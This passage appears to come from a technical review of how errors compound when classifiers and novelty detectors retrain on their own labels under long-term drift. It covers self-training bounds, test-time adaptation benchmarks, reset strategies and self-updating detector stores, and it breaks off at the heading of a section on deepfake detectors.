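The factor 2 / (1 − ρR) comes from counting wrong pseudo-labels. If the old classifier mislabels an input after the shift, that input was either already on the wrong side of the boundary or within ρ of it. It therefore contributed at least 1 − ρR to the old loss, so the share of wrong pseudo-labels is at most the old loss divided by 1 − ρR. The 2 appears because the new classifier may learn these wrong labels and may also make as many errors elsewhere. Training may settle on such a classifier because even a good one would disagree with the wrong labels.

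Repeating the argument over T updates shows that the initial loss grows by a factor of at most exp(cT), for some constant c. The factor per update is above 2, however small the shift, so the bound for an initial loss of 1% exceeds 100% after six updates. The loss itself can also grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of distributions in which it doubles every two updates, even with unlimited unlabelled data. A loss of 1% would reach 50% within 14 updates.

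Even without drift, the loss of a model that retrains on its own labels can grow, whereas a frozen classifier's loss would stay the same. The growth is at most linear, to T + 1 times the initial loss.

The outcome depends heavily on the shape of the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that an idealised form of self-training finds the best classifier after every shift, so errors do not carry over. Their proof assumes that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, the shifts are small, the first classifier is nearly optimal and unlabelled data are unlimited.

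### A bound that grows linearly

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the exponential bound with a linear one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error after T updates is at most

ε_0 + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

where ε_0 is the initial error, Δ is the average distance between the distributions of successive periods, and n is the number of inputs in each period. The term TΔ is the total distance the world has moved, and T/√n is the sampling error that builds up over the updates. The proof covers more kinds of loss and a less strict measure of distance than the earlier theorem.

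*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the accumulated error to the lack of true labels. But more updates also let the model learn from more data, so an intermediate number works best. On four datasets, including the portraits up to 2013, Wang and colleagues found that the final error first fell and then rose as they divided the same total shift into more steps.

The linear bound doesn't establish that self-training is better than leaving the model unchanged. It rests on a lemma that limits how much any fixed classifier's loss can change between two distributions. Applying that lemma to a classifier that never updates gives ε_0 + TΔ, which is the same limit without the sampling terms.

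The proof also assumes that a classifier's output changes smoothly with its input. Kumar and colleagues use pseudo-labels that jump from −1 to 1 at the decision boundary, and such labels can double the loss in one update even without drift. The linear result therefore does not rule out compounding when a model trains on labels like these.

Over decades, the difference between the two patterns is large. If an error of 1% is multiplied by 1.1 each year, it reaches 45% after 40 years. If it gains half a percentage point each year, it reaches 21%. (Both rates are illustrative.)

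| Years | Multiplied by 1.1 a year | Half a point added a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 6% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 11% |
| 30 | 17% | 16% |
| 40 | 45% | 21% |

The compounding error again stays smaller at first, here for 28 years. Extending a straight line through its first ten years would give an error of 7.4% in year 40.

We can't tell from the portrait results which pattern applies. Between the mid-1930s and about 1971, the error of gradual self-training rose from about 2% to 16%, which fits either compound growth of 6% a year or a steady rise of 0.4 percentage points a year. Compound growth would bring the error to the 50% expected from guessing within another 20 years, while a steady rise would bring it to about 32% after another 40.

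### A test with 7.5 million images per run

Researchers have also tested test-time adaptation, in which a model updates its weights after every batch of unlabelled inputs. The best-known method, Tent, lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, which pushes each prediction further towards the class that already has the highest probability. It updates only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers.

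*RDumb* (Press, Schneider et al., 2023) introduced the Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark (CCC) to test whether such methods stay stable. Each run has 7.5 million ImageNet images, ten times as many as the usual earlier test. Every image has two kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow. Over the run, one gets weaker as the other gets stronger, and then a new kind replaces the one that has faded.

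Press and colleagues kept difficulty nearly constant throughout each run. They measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on more than 463 million corrupted images and chose combinations of corruptions that kept accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2%. At each level, they ran nine sequences, with three speeds of change and three orderings of the corruptions.

EATA, one of the methods in the comparison, ignores uncertain and repetitive predictions and also pulls the weights back towards their original values. ETA is the same method without that pull. RDumb, the proposed method, is ETA with a full reset to the original weights every 1,000 batches. The last column also includes two shorter benchmarks.

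| Method | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard | Mean of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% | 20.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 9.2% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% | 35.5% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% | 37.9% |

On CCC alone, mean accuracy is 17.6% without adaptation, 1.9% for Tent, 30.8% for EATA and 32.6% for RDumb. Press and colleagues say a model has collapsed when it does worse than it would without adaptation. Tent collapsed at every difficulty level, and ETA collapsed at the two harder ones.

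A simpler method, which recalculates the average and spread of the network's features for each batch but does not change the learned weights, did not collapse. Its mean over the five benchmarks was 28.9%. Its errors cannot accumulate because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

Shorter tests had missed some of the failures. ETA reached 43.8% on a sequence of 750,000 images with no sign of collapse. With a vision transformer, EATA beat the unadapted model on that sequence (44.4% against 40.1%) but trailed it on CCC's medium level (38.5% against 42.0%). However, Tent was still stable after 100 million small CIFAR-10 images, so a long run doesn't always cause collapse.

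### Confidence rises while accuracy falls

Entropy minimisation can lower its objective without improving any answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong class a probability of 70% and the right class 30%, which is an entropy of 0.61. If adaptation raises the wrong class to 99%, the entropy falls to 0.06. A model can reach zero entropy by assigning every input to the same class with complete certainty.

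Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, show that a model retrained to minimise the entropy of its own predictions can end up predicting the same class for every input, even without drift. Their inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, with means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. The best boundary is at 0, where the model is right 84% of the time but unsure about the many inputs close to the boundary. Moving the boundary away from the data lowers the average entropy, so minimisation ends with a model that always predicts −1 and is right half the time.

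Entropy minimisation may help at first. Press and colleagues built a small model in which the corruption adds noise nearly at right angles to the difference between the classes. With moderate noise, adaptation found a good solution and stayed there. With stronger noise, accuracy rose and then collapsed, because the model could become more confident by relying on the noise. The weights also grew without limit. In a ResNet-50, however, this growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so monitoring the weights would have given no early warning.

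In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) likewise found that Tent's accuracy on images corrupted with snow rose briefly and then fell, while its uncertainty dropped quickly. They also ran a method called SAR through 15 kinds of corruption in succession without resetting it. Its accuracy was at least 50% on each of the first eight, but 26.5% on the ninth and 0.1% on the tenth, where the unadapted model scored 54.7%.

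### What adaptation does to the detector

A confidence detector that takes its score from an adapting model can lose its calibration before the model gets any worse. Suppose the detector flags every answer with a confidence below 80%. With two classes and logits of 1 and 0, the confidence is 73%, so the detector flags the answer. If adaptation doubles the gap between the logits, the confidence rises to 88% and the detector no longer flags the same answer to the same input. If adaptation doubled the gap for every input, the AUROC would not change.

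In practice the ranking can get worse too. Qingyang Zhang and colleagues tested Tent on separate kinds of corruption and found that it raised average accuracy from 39.8% to 52.8%. But a threshold that caught 95% of wrong answers would also have flagged 70.1% of correct ones, up from 67.5% without adaptation. When they mixed images of new classes into the stream, entropy minimisation left the model almost equally confident in its correct answers, its wrong answers and its answers on those images.

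Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024) measured the effect on novelty detection directly in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*. Half of each batch was corrupted images of known classes, and the other half was corrupted images of house numbers, which were novel. The models adapted to 15 kinds of corruption in turn, without a reset.

| Adaptation | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
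|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 0.779 | 53.3% | 0.606 |
| Tent | 79.4% | 0.654 | 54.7% | 0.650 |
| EATA | 80.9% | 0.843 | 60.6% | 0.886 |
| Tent with UniEnt | 84.3% | 0.923 | 59.1% | 0.893 |

Adaptation doesn't always harm a detector. Tent damaged detection on CIFAR-10 but improved it slightly on CIFAR-100, and EATA improved it on both. Gao and colleagues propose UniEnt, which uses the original model's features to estimate which inputs are novel. It then raises the entropy of predictions on those inputs and lowers it on the rest. UniEnt would probably protect detection less well if drift made the original features less useful.

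Bar and colleagues adjust the model until its entropies have the same distribution as they had on the original data, rather than minimising them. If the data have not changed, the distributions already match and the model needs no adjustment. In their two-class example, the method restored the accuracy lost when both classes shifted.

The method assumes that drift changes how inputs look but introduces no new classes. If a tenth of the inputs came from new classes, forcing the entropies back to their old distribution could hide those inputs, because an entropy detector would return to its original total number of alarms.

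Once the detector stops raising alarms, the model's errors can compound. Many adaptation methods, including EATA, learn only from low-entropy predictions, so a wrong prediction that has become confident passes the filter and is used in the next update. It also no longer raises an alarm that would prompt someone to supply the correct label.

### Why resetting worked, and when it would not

RDumb resets every 1,000 batches of 64 images, or about 117 times in a run of 7.5 million images. Each reset removes all the error that has accumulated since the last one. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly, reaching its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 batches and then declining more slowly than it rose. The interval also matters little. On a separate set of corruptions, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 batches and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

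Resetting also depends on the original model remaining a good starting point, which it would not under long-term drift. On CCC, it is as good for the last image as for the first, because the benchmark holds difficulty constant and all the images belong to the 1,000 classes the model already knows.

Kumar and colleagues in effect reset the portrait model in 1969 when they adapted the original model using only data from the final period. Its accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 83.8% under gradual adaptation. On the rotated digits, the same approach gave 33.0% instead of 87.9%. A reset discards useful adaptation along with the accumulated error, and more of that adaptation is lost the further the data have shifted. Engineers could return to a more recent version instead, but they would need some correctly labelled data to check that it had not already begun to fail.

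Two methods from 2026 try to reset the model only when necessary. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets it when the entropy of predictions departs sharply from its recent average, which raised accuracy on CCC's medium level from 41.6% to 44.2%. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) uses a different sign of collapse, the model assigning almost everything to a few classes. It averages the logits over a batch, applies softmax, and uses the negative entropy of the result, C, to measure concentration. With 1,000 classes, C rises from −6.9 towards 0 as the predictions concentrate on one class. When C rises above its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output first, because damage from wrong labels tends to begin there, and resets more layers the further C has risen. It also pulls the weights towards values that mattered for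 earlier conditions, which recovers some of what a reset erases.

On CCC's hard level, this raised the accuracy of ROID, a recent method, to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% when ROID reset every 1,000 batches. In a smaller test, making every reset a full one lowered average accuracy over the three levels from 38.3% to 35.4%. Mishra, however, found that a different kind of partial reset, which blends all the weights with their original values, did worse than a full reset.

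Resetting on a fixed schedule also works poorly when change is irregular. When Lim and colleagues randomly varied the length of each corruption on the hard level, resetting ROID every 1,000 batches lowered its accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%. Their own method reached 21.6%.

Newer methods can still collapse. In the same paper's tests with a ResNet-50, EATA scored 0.8% on the hard level, below the unadapted model's 1.3%, although it had avoided collapse on that level in 2023. COME had kept SAR stable through all 15 corruptions in the COME paper's tests on a vision transformer, but adding it to ETA in the ResNet-50 tests lowered accuracy on the easy level from 43.2% to 6.3%.

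Lim and colleagues also found that accuracy improved when they lowered the threshold so that the method sometimes reset a model that was adapting correctly. They attribute this to the resets interrupting biased updates. It also helps that the original model remained a good place to restart throughout their benchmarks. If it had become obsolete, each unnecessary reset would do more harm.

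## Detectors that update themselves

A novelty detector can learn from its own decisions even if its underlying network never changes. It stores some of the inputs it has classified as familiar or novel, then compares later inputs with them. It might adapt to drift this way without anyone labelling data. But a misclassified input, once stored, can distort later decisions, including which inputs to store next.

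### Storing what looks familiar or novel

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, extend the nearest-neighbour detector in this way. Their method, AdaODD, has three steps:

1. Store the features of the training images, each with a weight of 1.
2. For a new input, find the nearest stored items, multiply each distance by the item's weight and average the results. A high average means a novel input.
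3. If the score is well above the threshold, store the input with a larger weight, such as 5 or 10. If it is well below, store it with a weight of 1.

The larger weight is needed because novel inputs often resemble one another. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a new input lies 1.4 from the nearest training image, so the detector flags it. If the store already held a similar novel input 0.7 away, the new input would look familiar without the larger weight. With a weight of 5, that distance counts as 3.5 and the detector still flags the input.

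At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, AdaODD missed 7% of novel images on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary nearest-neighbour detector missed 31%. On ImageNet, the miss rates were 16% and 54%. These tests were favourable to AdaODD because every incoming image was novel. Mixing familiar images into the CIFAR-10 stream barely changed the miss rates, but the researchers mixed whole datasets, so novel images were presumably still common.

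The updates also affected calibration. When Yi-Fan Zhang and colleagues retested familiar ImageNet images after the updates, the false-alarm rate had risen from 5% to an average of 6.9%. A slightly stricter rule for storing inputs kept the false-alarm rate at 5.6%, but with a miss rate of 30%.

In one of their failed experiments, performance depended heavily on which items were stored. They scored inputs by whether they were closer to stored novel items or to stored familiar ones. The AUROC was 0.998 when the novel examples were correctly labelled, but 0.018 when the detector picked them itself, which means it ranked almost every pair of novel and familiar inputs in the wrong order. They attribute this to the store starting empty and to some of the picks being familiar.

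Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, store only suspected novelties, in a queue with a fixed number of places. Once the queue is full, a new input enters only if it resembles the training images less than the least novel-looking item already there. The novelty score is

S(x) = similarity to stored suspects − similarity to familiar examples

On CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC for far novelty from 0.824 to 0.936, and for near novelty from 0.802 to 0.821.

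Two tests also changed the kind of novelty partway through a stream, while the familiar images came from the same dataset throughout. OODD missed 35% of texture images when these came first and 45% when they came after scenes and house numbers, probably because items from the earlier novelties were still in its queue. The detector without a queue missed 54%. AdaODD, which never discards anything, did better on textures after three other kinds of novelty, missing 4% instead of 16%.

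OODD's queue fills up even when few novel images arrive. In a stream of 10,000 familiar and 100 novel images, the novel ones could fill at most 5% of a queue with 2,048 places. Yang and colleagues observed that familiar images accumulate in very large queues and make detection worse. Their later method, described in *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), penalises stored items for resembling the average training image of any known class. Its average miss rate on four sets of novel images was 6.7%, compared with 14% for an earlier self-updating method.

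Learning from unlabelled inputs can work over several rounds. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila updated detectors for medical images in five or ten rounds, each time relabelling all the images collected so far (*Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*). On chest X-rays, their method's AUROC averaged 0.909 over the rounds, compared with 0.853 for a fixed Mahalanobis detector.

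Novel images made up 10–20% of their streams, which probably helped. When novelty is rare, most alarms are false, so a detector that learned from its own alarms would learn mostly from familiar images mislabeled as novel.

### How wrong items attract more wrong items

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, analyses when such mistakes feed on themselves. Let ρ be the share of stored items that are wrong, such as familiar inputs in a store of suspected novelties. The model assumes that the chance of the next stored item being wrong is

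q(ρ) = a + bρ

Here a is the chance that a wrong item enters a store that has none, and b measures how strongly the wrong items already stored raise the chance of adding more. A familiar input in a store of suspected novel inputs makes similar familiar inputs look more novel, so the detector becomes more likely to store them too.

As in the earlier formula for compounding error, the wrong share settles, on average, at a / (1 − b), where new items contain the same share of errors as the store. With a = 0.03, the settled share depends on b as follows:

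| b | Settled share of wrong items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.97 or more | 100% |

The store ends up entirely wrong if a + b is 1 or more. When b alone is 1 or more, any a above zero is enough, because new items always contain a larger share of errors than the store does.

A strong feedback loop can look harmless in a short test. Suppose each batch replaces 1% of a store that starts clean, and a is 0.03. After 138 batches, the wrong share is about 3% with b = 0.5 and 4% with b = 0.95. After 1,400 batches, it is 6% and 30%, respectively.

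The share of stored examples that are wrong can also fall. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) reports on a classifier that stores examples of each class. When every stored example initially belonged to the wrong class, the correct share rose steadily to 66% with one network and 73% with another. This is consistent with the share of errors settling well below 100%, although the test did not involve novel inputs.

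If the relationship between ρ and q is S-shaped instead of straight, the store can have two stable levels of error. Balachandran proves that a slow change in conditions could then leave the error fairly low for a long time before it jumped. Undoing the last small change would not bring the error back down. The experiments did not test for such a jump.

### Collapse when novelties are rare

Balachandran tested self-updating detectors in 96 settings, which combined different networks with familiar and novel datasets of images, text or documents. Novel inputs made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of each stream and arrived at random or in bursts. One detector stored suspected novelties, and another stored inputs that looked familiar. Both stored a fixed share of every batch.

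On bursty streams with at most 10% novel inputs, more than 90% of the inputs the detector had stored as novel were familiar. Its AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than without updates, and 0.114 lower in a replication that used the same 96 settings with new random seeds. For the detector that stored familiar-looking inputs, AUROC fell by 0.026, and by 0.028 in the replication.

Bursts are harmful because they leave long stretches with no novel inputs. During these stretches, a detector that must store a fixed share of each batch can store only familiar inputs. When Balachandran raised that share from 5% to 50% in 12 of the settings, the average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.37. As it failed, the detector also came to flag almost nothing at its fixed threshold, so an operator would have seen few false alarms.

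The measured values of a and b help to separate forced mistakes from feedback. The last column applies the formula to them.

| Novel share of the stream | a | b | Settled share of wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

At 1%, 94% of the store would be wrong even without feedback, so compounding adds almost nothing. Emptying the store periodically, as engineers reset an adapting classifier, would not help because it would refill with familiar inputs. At 10%, feedback raises the share that is wrong from 17% to 74%, so compounding accounts for most of the errors.

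Balachandran emphasises a b of about 0.947, calculated from all the streams together, and concludes that such detectors are close to the critical value by design. This pooled figure overstates the feedback, because streams with few novelties have both dirtier stores and more wrong admissions. Among streams with the same novel share, b is always lower.

The tested detectors are also simpler than the published methods. OODD compares candidates with fixed training examples, so wrong items in its queue don't cause it to admit more. AdaODD compares candidates with its own store, but it uses a threshold to decide what to keep instead of taking a fixed share. The experiments therefore show that a common design is dangerous, but not that either published method would fail as badly.

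### A threshold that was wrong from the start

Leaving a detector unchanged avoids self-poisoning but doesn't guarantee calibration. Balachandran set a fixed detector's threshold on training data, targeting a 10% false-alarm rate. On familiar test data, the actual rate averaged 19.4%. When Balachandran set the threshold on held-out test data instead, the rate was 10.0%.

This shift was between training and test sets, so it does not measure ageing over years. Part of it may not reflect any change in the world, because the experiments rescaled all the features using the training data. That would probably make training inputs look more typical than new ones even if both came from the same source.

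The main difference was in how widely the features varied, so correcting their averages did nothing to restore calibration. Correcting both averages and spreads closed about 75% of the gap when the corrections came from data known to be familiar, but only 38% when the detector estimated them from the unlabelled stream.

### A gate that the stream cannot influence

To stop wrong items from attracting others, Balachandran proposes admitting inputs only on evidence that the stream cannot alter. The method, called WARDEN, works as follows:

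1. Before deployment, set aside a reserve of familiar inputs and freeze the scoring rule.
2. Compute each new input's conformal p-value against the reserve.
3. Convert it into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for familiar inputs. Here e = 0.1 / p^0.9.
4. From each batch of 64, admit the j inputs with the highest e-values, using the largest j for which all of them have an e-value of at least 640/j.

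Since j can't exceed 64, every admitted input needs an e-value of at least 10, which means a p-value of about 0.006 or less. The calculation doesn't use the store, so b is zero. With a reserve of 1,500 inputs, Balachandran proves that wrong admissions average at most 0.62 per batch, with 95% confidence over the choice of reserve. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the novel inputs.

In 4,800 runs, wrongly admitted items never made up more than 11.1% of the store, and the false alarm rate averaged 5.6% against a target of 10%. The proof limits the number of wrongly admitted items, but it limits their share only if enough real novelties also enter the store. If the stream contained no real novelties, every admitted item would be wrong.

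The gate is very strict at these settings. With 1,500 inputs in the reserve, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,501, which gives an e-value of about 72. The rule therefore admits nothing unless at least nine of the 64 inputs stand out together, so a new kind of object that appeared once a day would never enter the store.

The gate makes updating safe but removes its benefit. WARDEN ranks inputs with the original score, so its AUROC is the same as the fixed detector's by design. It can also raise an alarm by comparing inputs with the store, but this second check did not improve the median detection rate. Splitting the false-alarm allowance between the two checks lowered the detection rate by a median of 11 percentage points, compared with giving the original score the whole allowance.

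This contrasts with the large gains reported for AdaODD and OODD. In Balachandran's settings, even adding thousands of correctly identified familiar inputs changed the AUROC by less than 0.005. The difference may come from the rescaled features or from the streams, since the AdaODD tests in particular contained many novel images.

### When the reserve ages

WARDEN's guarantee requires new familiar inputs to be exchangeable with the reserve. That was true in the experiments because the reserve came from the same test data as the familiar inputs in the stream, but it would stop being true over decades.

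Suppose familiar scores follow a Gaussian whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each year. The chance that a familiar input reaches the loosest cut-off, a p-value of 0.006, would rise from 0.6% to 6.5% after 10 years, 30% after 20 and 69% after 30. Fewer than this would enter the store at first, because the cut-off is stricter when few inputs stand out. Wrongly stored items still would not cause others to be stored, so the gate prevents errors from compounding, but errors still grow as familiar inputs drift away from the reserve.

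Refilling the reserve with inputs the detector accepts would make errors compound again, even without drift. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the detector flags the top 5%. A reserve refilled with accepted inputs contains no score above 0.95, so the new threshold is 95% of 0.95, or about 0.90. Each refill lowers the threshold by another 5%, and after ten refills the detector flags 43% of familiar inputs.

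Balachandran's other method, CDC, avoids this problem by recalibrating on every input in the unlabelled stream. Suppose the target false-alarm rate is 10% and at most 20% of inputs are novel. The detector then flags the highest-scoring 8% of the stream. At least 80% of the stream is familiar, so even if every flagged input were familiar, the false-alarm rate would be at most 10%.

CDC estimates the upper limit on the novel share from p-values computed against the old reserve. In 1,695 runs where the old threshold gave clearly too many false alarms, CDC kept the average false-alarm rate at 4.2% and the highest at 7.5%. Its median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set with labels achieved.

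The estimate can be too low if drift lowers the scores of familiar inputs or if novel inputs resemble ordinary familiar ones. Operators can avoid the assumption behind the estimate by choosing a limit themselves. But the method weakens when novel inputs are common, and they made up at most 10% of those runs. If half the stream were novel and CDC estimated this correctly, it would flag only 5% of all inputs, missing at least 90% of the novel ones.

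### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

No amount of unlabelled data can fully solve this problem. Balachandran proves this by comparing two scenarios that produce the same stream. For example, the stream might contain 10,000 inputs, the detector might have a target of 10% false alarms, and one region might originally have contained the highest-scoring tenth of familiar inputs.

In one world, 9,500 inputs are familiar and unchanged, so 950 of them fall in that region. The other 500 are novel and all fall in the region, with the same distribution of scores as the familiar inputs there, which brings the total to 1,450. In the other world, all 10,000 inputs are familiar, but harmless drift has moved more of them into the region, so it again contains 1,450 inputs with the same distribution of scores.

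A detector without labels must treat the two streams alike. To keep false alarms at 10% in the world with only drift, it can flag at most 1,000 inputs, or 69% of those in the region. In the world with novel inputs, the same rule catches only 69% of the novel inputs. A detector with correct labels could catch them all at the same 10% false-alarm rate.

For a target false-alarm rate α and a novel share π, the limit on the detection rate is

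α / (π + α(1 − π))

With α = 0.1, this is 92% when 1% of inputs are novel, 69% at 5%, 53% at 10% and 18% at 50%. A longer record would not raise the limit, because the two worlds produce the same data no matter how long the detector runs.

The limit applies to novel inputs that resemble rare familiar ones, so a detector can exceed it on more obvious novelties. A detector can also fall far below it, as WARDEN did when Balachandran moved novel inputs 90% of the way towards their nearest familiar examples. WARDEN's detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, although its store stayed clean. CDC's 67% is close to the 69% limit, but most of the novel inputs in its tests were easier to distinguish than those in the proof, so the result doesn't show that CDC is nearly optimal.

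In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend a theorem they first published in 2022 about what a detector can learn before it is deployed. They call detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the data increase. The same algorithm must do this for every permitted pair of familiar and novel distributions.

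They prove that this is impossible if every possible pair is permitted, because familiar and novel inputs may then overlap. The training data are the same whatever novelties come later, so the algorithm can't learn from them which detector to choose.

Detection is not always learnable, even when novel and familiar inputs do not overlap. But Fang and colleagues find several cases in which it is, including images whose objects and style differ clearly from the familiar ones. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

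Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a gap between familiar and novel inputs makes detection learnable. If every novel input is more than some known distance from all possible familiar ones, a detector can accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill in the familiar region. They also prove that detection is learnable if familiar and novel inputs don't overlap and the density of either group changes smoothly.

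Yi-Fan Zhang and colleagues cite the 2022 theorem as a reason to learn from inputs that arrive after deployment. Balachandran's result limits how much this can help. Those inputs provide information about the mixture of familiar and novel inputs, but without labels or further assumptions, a detector can't always tell which part of the mixture is novel.

Drift also undermines the guarantee that a gap provides. Suppose the known distance is 1 and familiar inputs move 0.1 further from the training data each year. After just over ten years, even inputs that started right beside a training example could be more than 1 away from every training example, and the detector would flag them as novel. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that familiar inputs keep the same distribution as the training data.

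## What decades of steady drift would do to each kind of detector

No dated test of a novelty detector covers much more than ten years, so any figure for forty years must come from a model. A very simple model can separate the main cases. Suppose a detector measures one number for each input, and these numbers follow the Gaussian N(0, 1) for familiar inputs. The detector flags any value more than 1.96 from the mean, which gives a 5% false-alarm rate. The mean then rises by 0.1 standard deviations a year. The right answers don't change, so the shifted inputs still count as familiar and flagging them is a false alarm.

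### Frozen, rolling and self-updated references

A frozen reference compares every new input with the original training data. A rolling reference compares it with recent data, here all the inputs since the last refit. A self-updated reference also uses recent data, but only the inputs that the detector accepted as familiar. (The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) includes the choice of reference window in its general scheme for detecting drift.)

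The table gives the share of familiar inputs that each version flags. The last two columns differ only in how often the detector re-estimates the mean and standard deviation.

| Years | Frozen | Rolling, refitted yearly | Self-updated yearly | Self-updated every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 17% | 5.1% | 19% | 16% |
| 20 | 52% | 5.1% | 20% | 32% |
| 30 | 85% | 5.1% | 20% | 48% |
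| 40 | 98% | 5.1% | 20% | 64% |

The frozen detector's false alarm rate grows but doesn't compound. If the drift stopped in year 20, the rate would stay at 52%. The early years could look like compounding because the rate rises slowly at first, to 7.9% after five years, and then faster. Extending the trend of those five years in a straight line would give 28% after 40 years instead of 98%.

The result also depends on the drift keeping its direction. If the mean moved up or down by 0.1 at random each year, many of the moves would cancel out, and after 40 years the frozen detector would flag about 10% of familiar inputs on average.

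The rolling detector stays almost perfectly calibrated while the data drifts four standard deviations from where it started. But it compares new data with last year's, not with the data used to train the model it protects. If engineers never retrain that model and it eventually starts to fail, the rolling detector gives no warning.

Suppose that after 40 years the novel inputs resemble the original data, so they follow N(0, 1) while familiar inputs follow N(4, 1). The frozen detector flags 98% of the familiar inputs and 5% of the novel ones, and its AUROC is about 0.005. The rolling detector's AUROC is 0.994. Kyoto's network traffic showed a milder version of this pattern, with later attacks closer to the old normal traffic than later normal traffic was. If the novel inputs were instead centered around 7, beyond the familiar ones, the frozen detector's AUROC would be 0.98, but it would still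 flag nearly everything.

Fixed and rolling references each miss something, so some engineers use both. *Q-TRACE* (2026) looks for attacks on quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys using light. One of its rolling tests compares the latest 32 time windows with the 48 before them. The centres of the two blocks are 40 windows apart, so steady drift produces 40 windows' worth of change however old the system is. An attack that builds up slowly enough can evade this test. A fixed comparison with the system's original state eventually catches such an attack, but it loses sensitivity as normal drift accumulates. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) also implements both versions, for large-scale online retail, and notes that the fixed one needs much less computation.

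Each update narrows the range of inputs the self-updated detector accepts, so its errors compound, as they do with a reserve refilled only with accepted inputs. Without drift, yearly updates would raise its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 18%, where it would settle. With drift, the rate would settle at about 20%.

If the detector updates only every five years, the mean moves half a standard deviation between updates. The detector then discards many of the inputs that would reveal the move, so its reference falls further behind with each update. A rolling detector that refitted every five years on all its inputs would never exceed 7.9%, so most of the 64% in the table comes from the detector refitting only on inputs it has accepted.

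### Twelve combinations of detector and policy

The four families differ too much to summarize in one number, so the table below gives the most likely failure for each family under each policy. "Measured" means an experiment found this kind of failure, though never over several decades. "Extrapolated" means the prediction follows from a mechanism or a worked example.

| Family | Frozen | Rolling | Self-updated |
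|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Silence: more novel photographs pass (measured, ten periods) | Silence: most scores reject too few apps (measured, 30 months) | Silence: confidence rises as accuracy falls (measured, simulated drift) |
| Density | Silence if inputs get simpler, constant alarm if they get busier (extrapolated) | Silence about slow change, inversion for simple novel images (extrapolated) | Constant alarm as the accepted range narrows (extrapolated) |
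| Distance | Inversion (measured, ten years of network traffic) | Silence: the apps rated most familiar contain many errors (measured, 30 months) | Silence when novelty is rare (measured, simulated streams) |
| Ensemble | Silence under mild shift (measured, artificial data) | Silence: members fit the same recent data (extrapolated) | Silence: members learn the same wrong labels (extrapolated) |

Silence is the most dangerous of the three failures because an operator can easily mistake it for good performance, while constant alarm is obvious. Inversion can occur with either, and operators can detect it only with labeled data.

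*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes an unusually long test relevant to the frozen density detector. They trained a 13-billion-parameter language model only on text from before 1931, then measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of historical events. According to the passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, events became more surprising after the training data ended, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the increase levelled off.

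A fixed threshold on that score would probably raise more alarms for later decades, up to a plateau. But the researchers set no threshold, and newsworthy events may drift differently from ordinary text. The plateau also doesn't show that the world stopped changing, since a score may stop rising once nearly everything is unfamiliar.

Combining detectors from different families doesn't remove the problem of the frozen reference. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) converts the scores of 14 detectors into p-values and merges them, so one detector's blind spot matters less. But every p-value is still computed against the same original data, so a harmless change that lowers most of them would cause constant false alarms.

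They also test whole windows of inputs by measuring the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of scores. Suppose an operator in the drifting-number model applies this test to the number itself, comparing 10,000 inputs from one year with 10,000 from the next. The expected gap is 0.04, and chance alone would produce a gap above 0.019 only 5% of the time. The operator would therefore almost certainly detect the drift in its first year, long before individual alarms became noticeably more common, but would find it harder to decide whether the drift does any harm.

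### Age and competence in deepfake detectors

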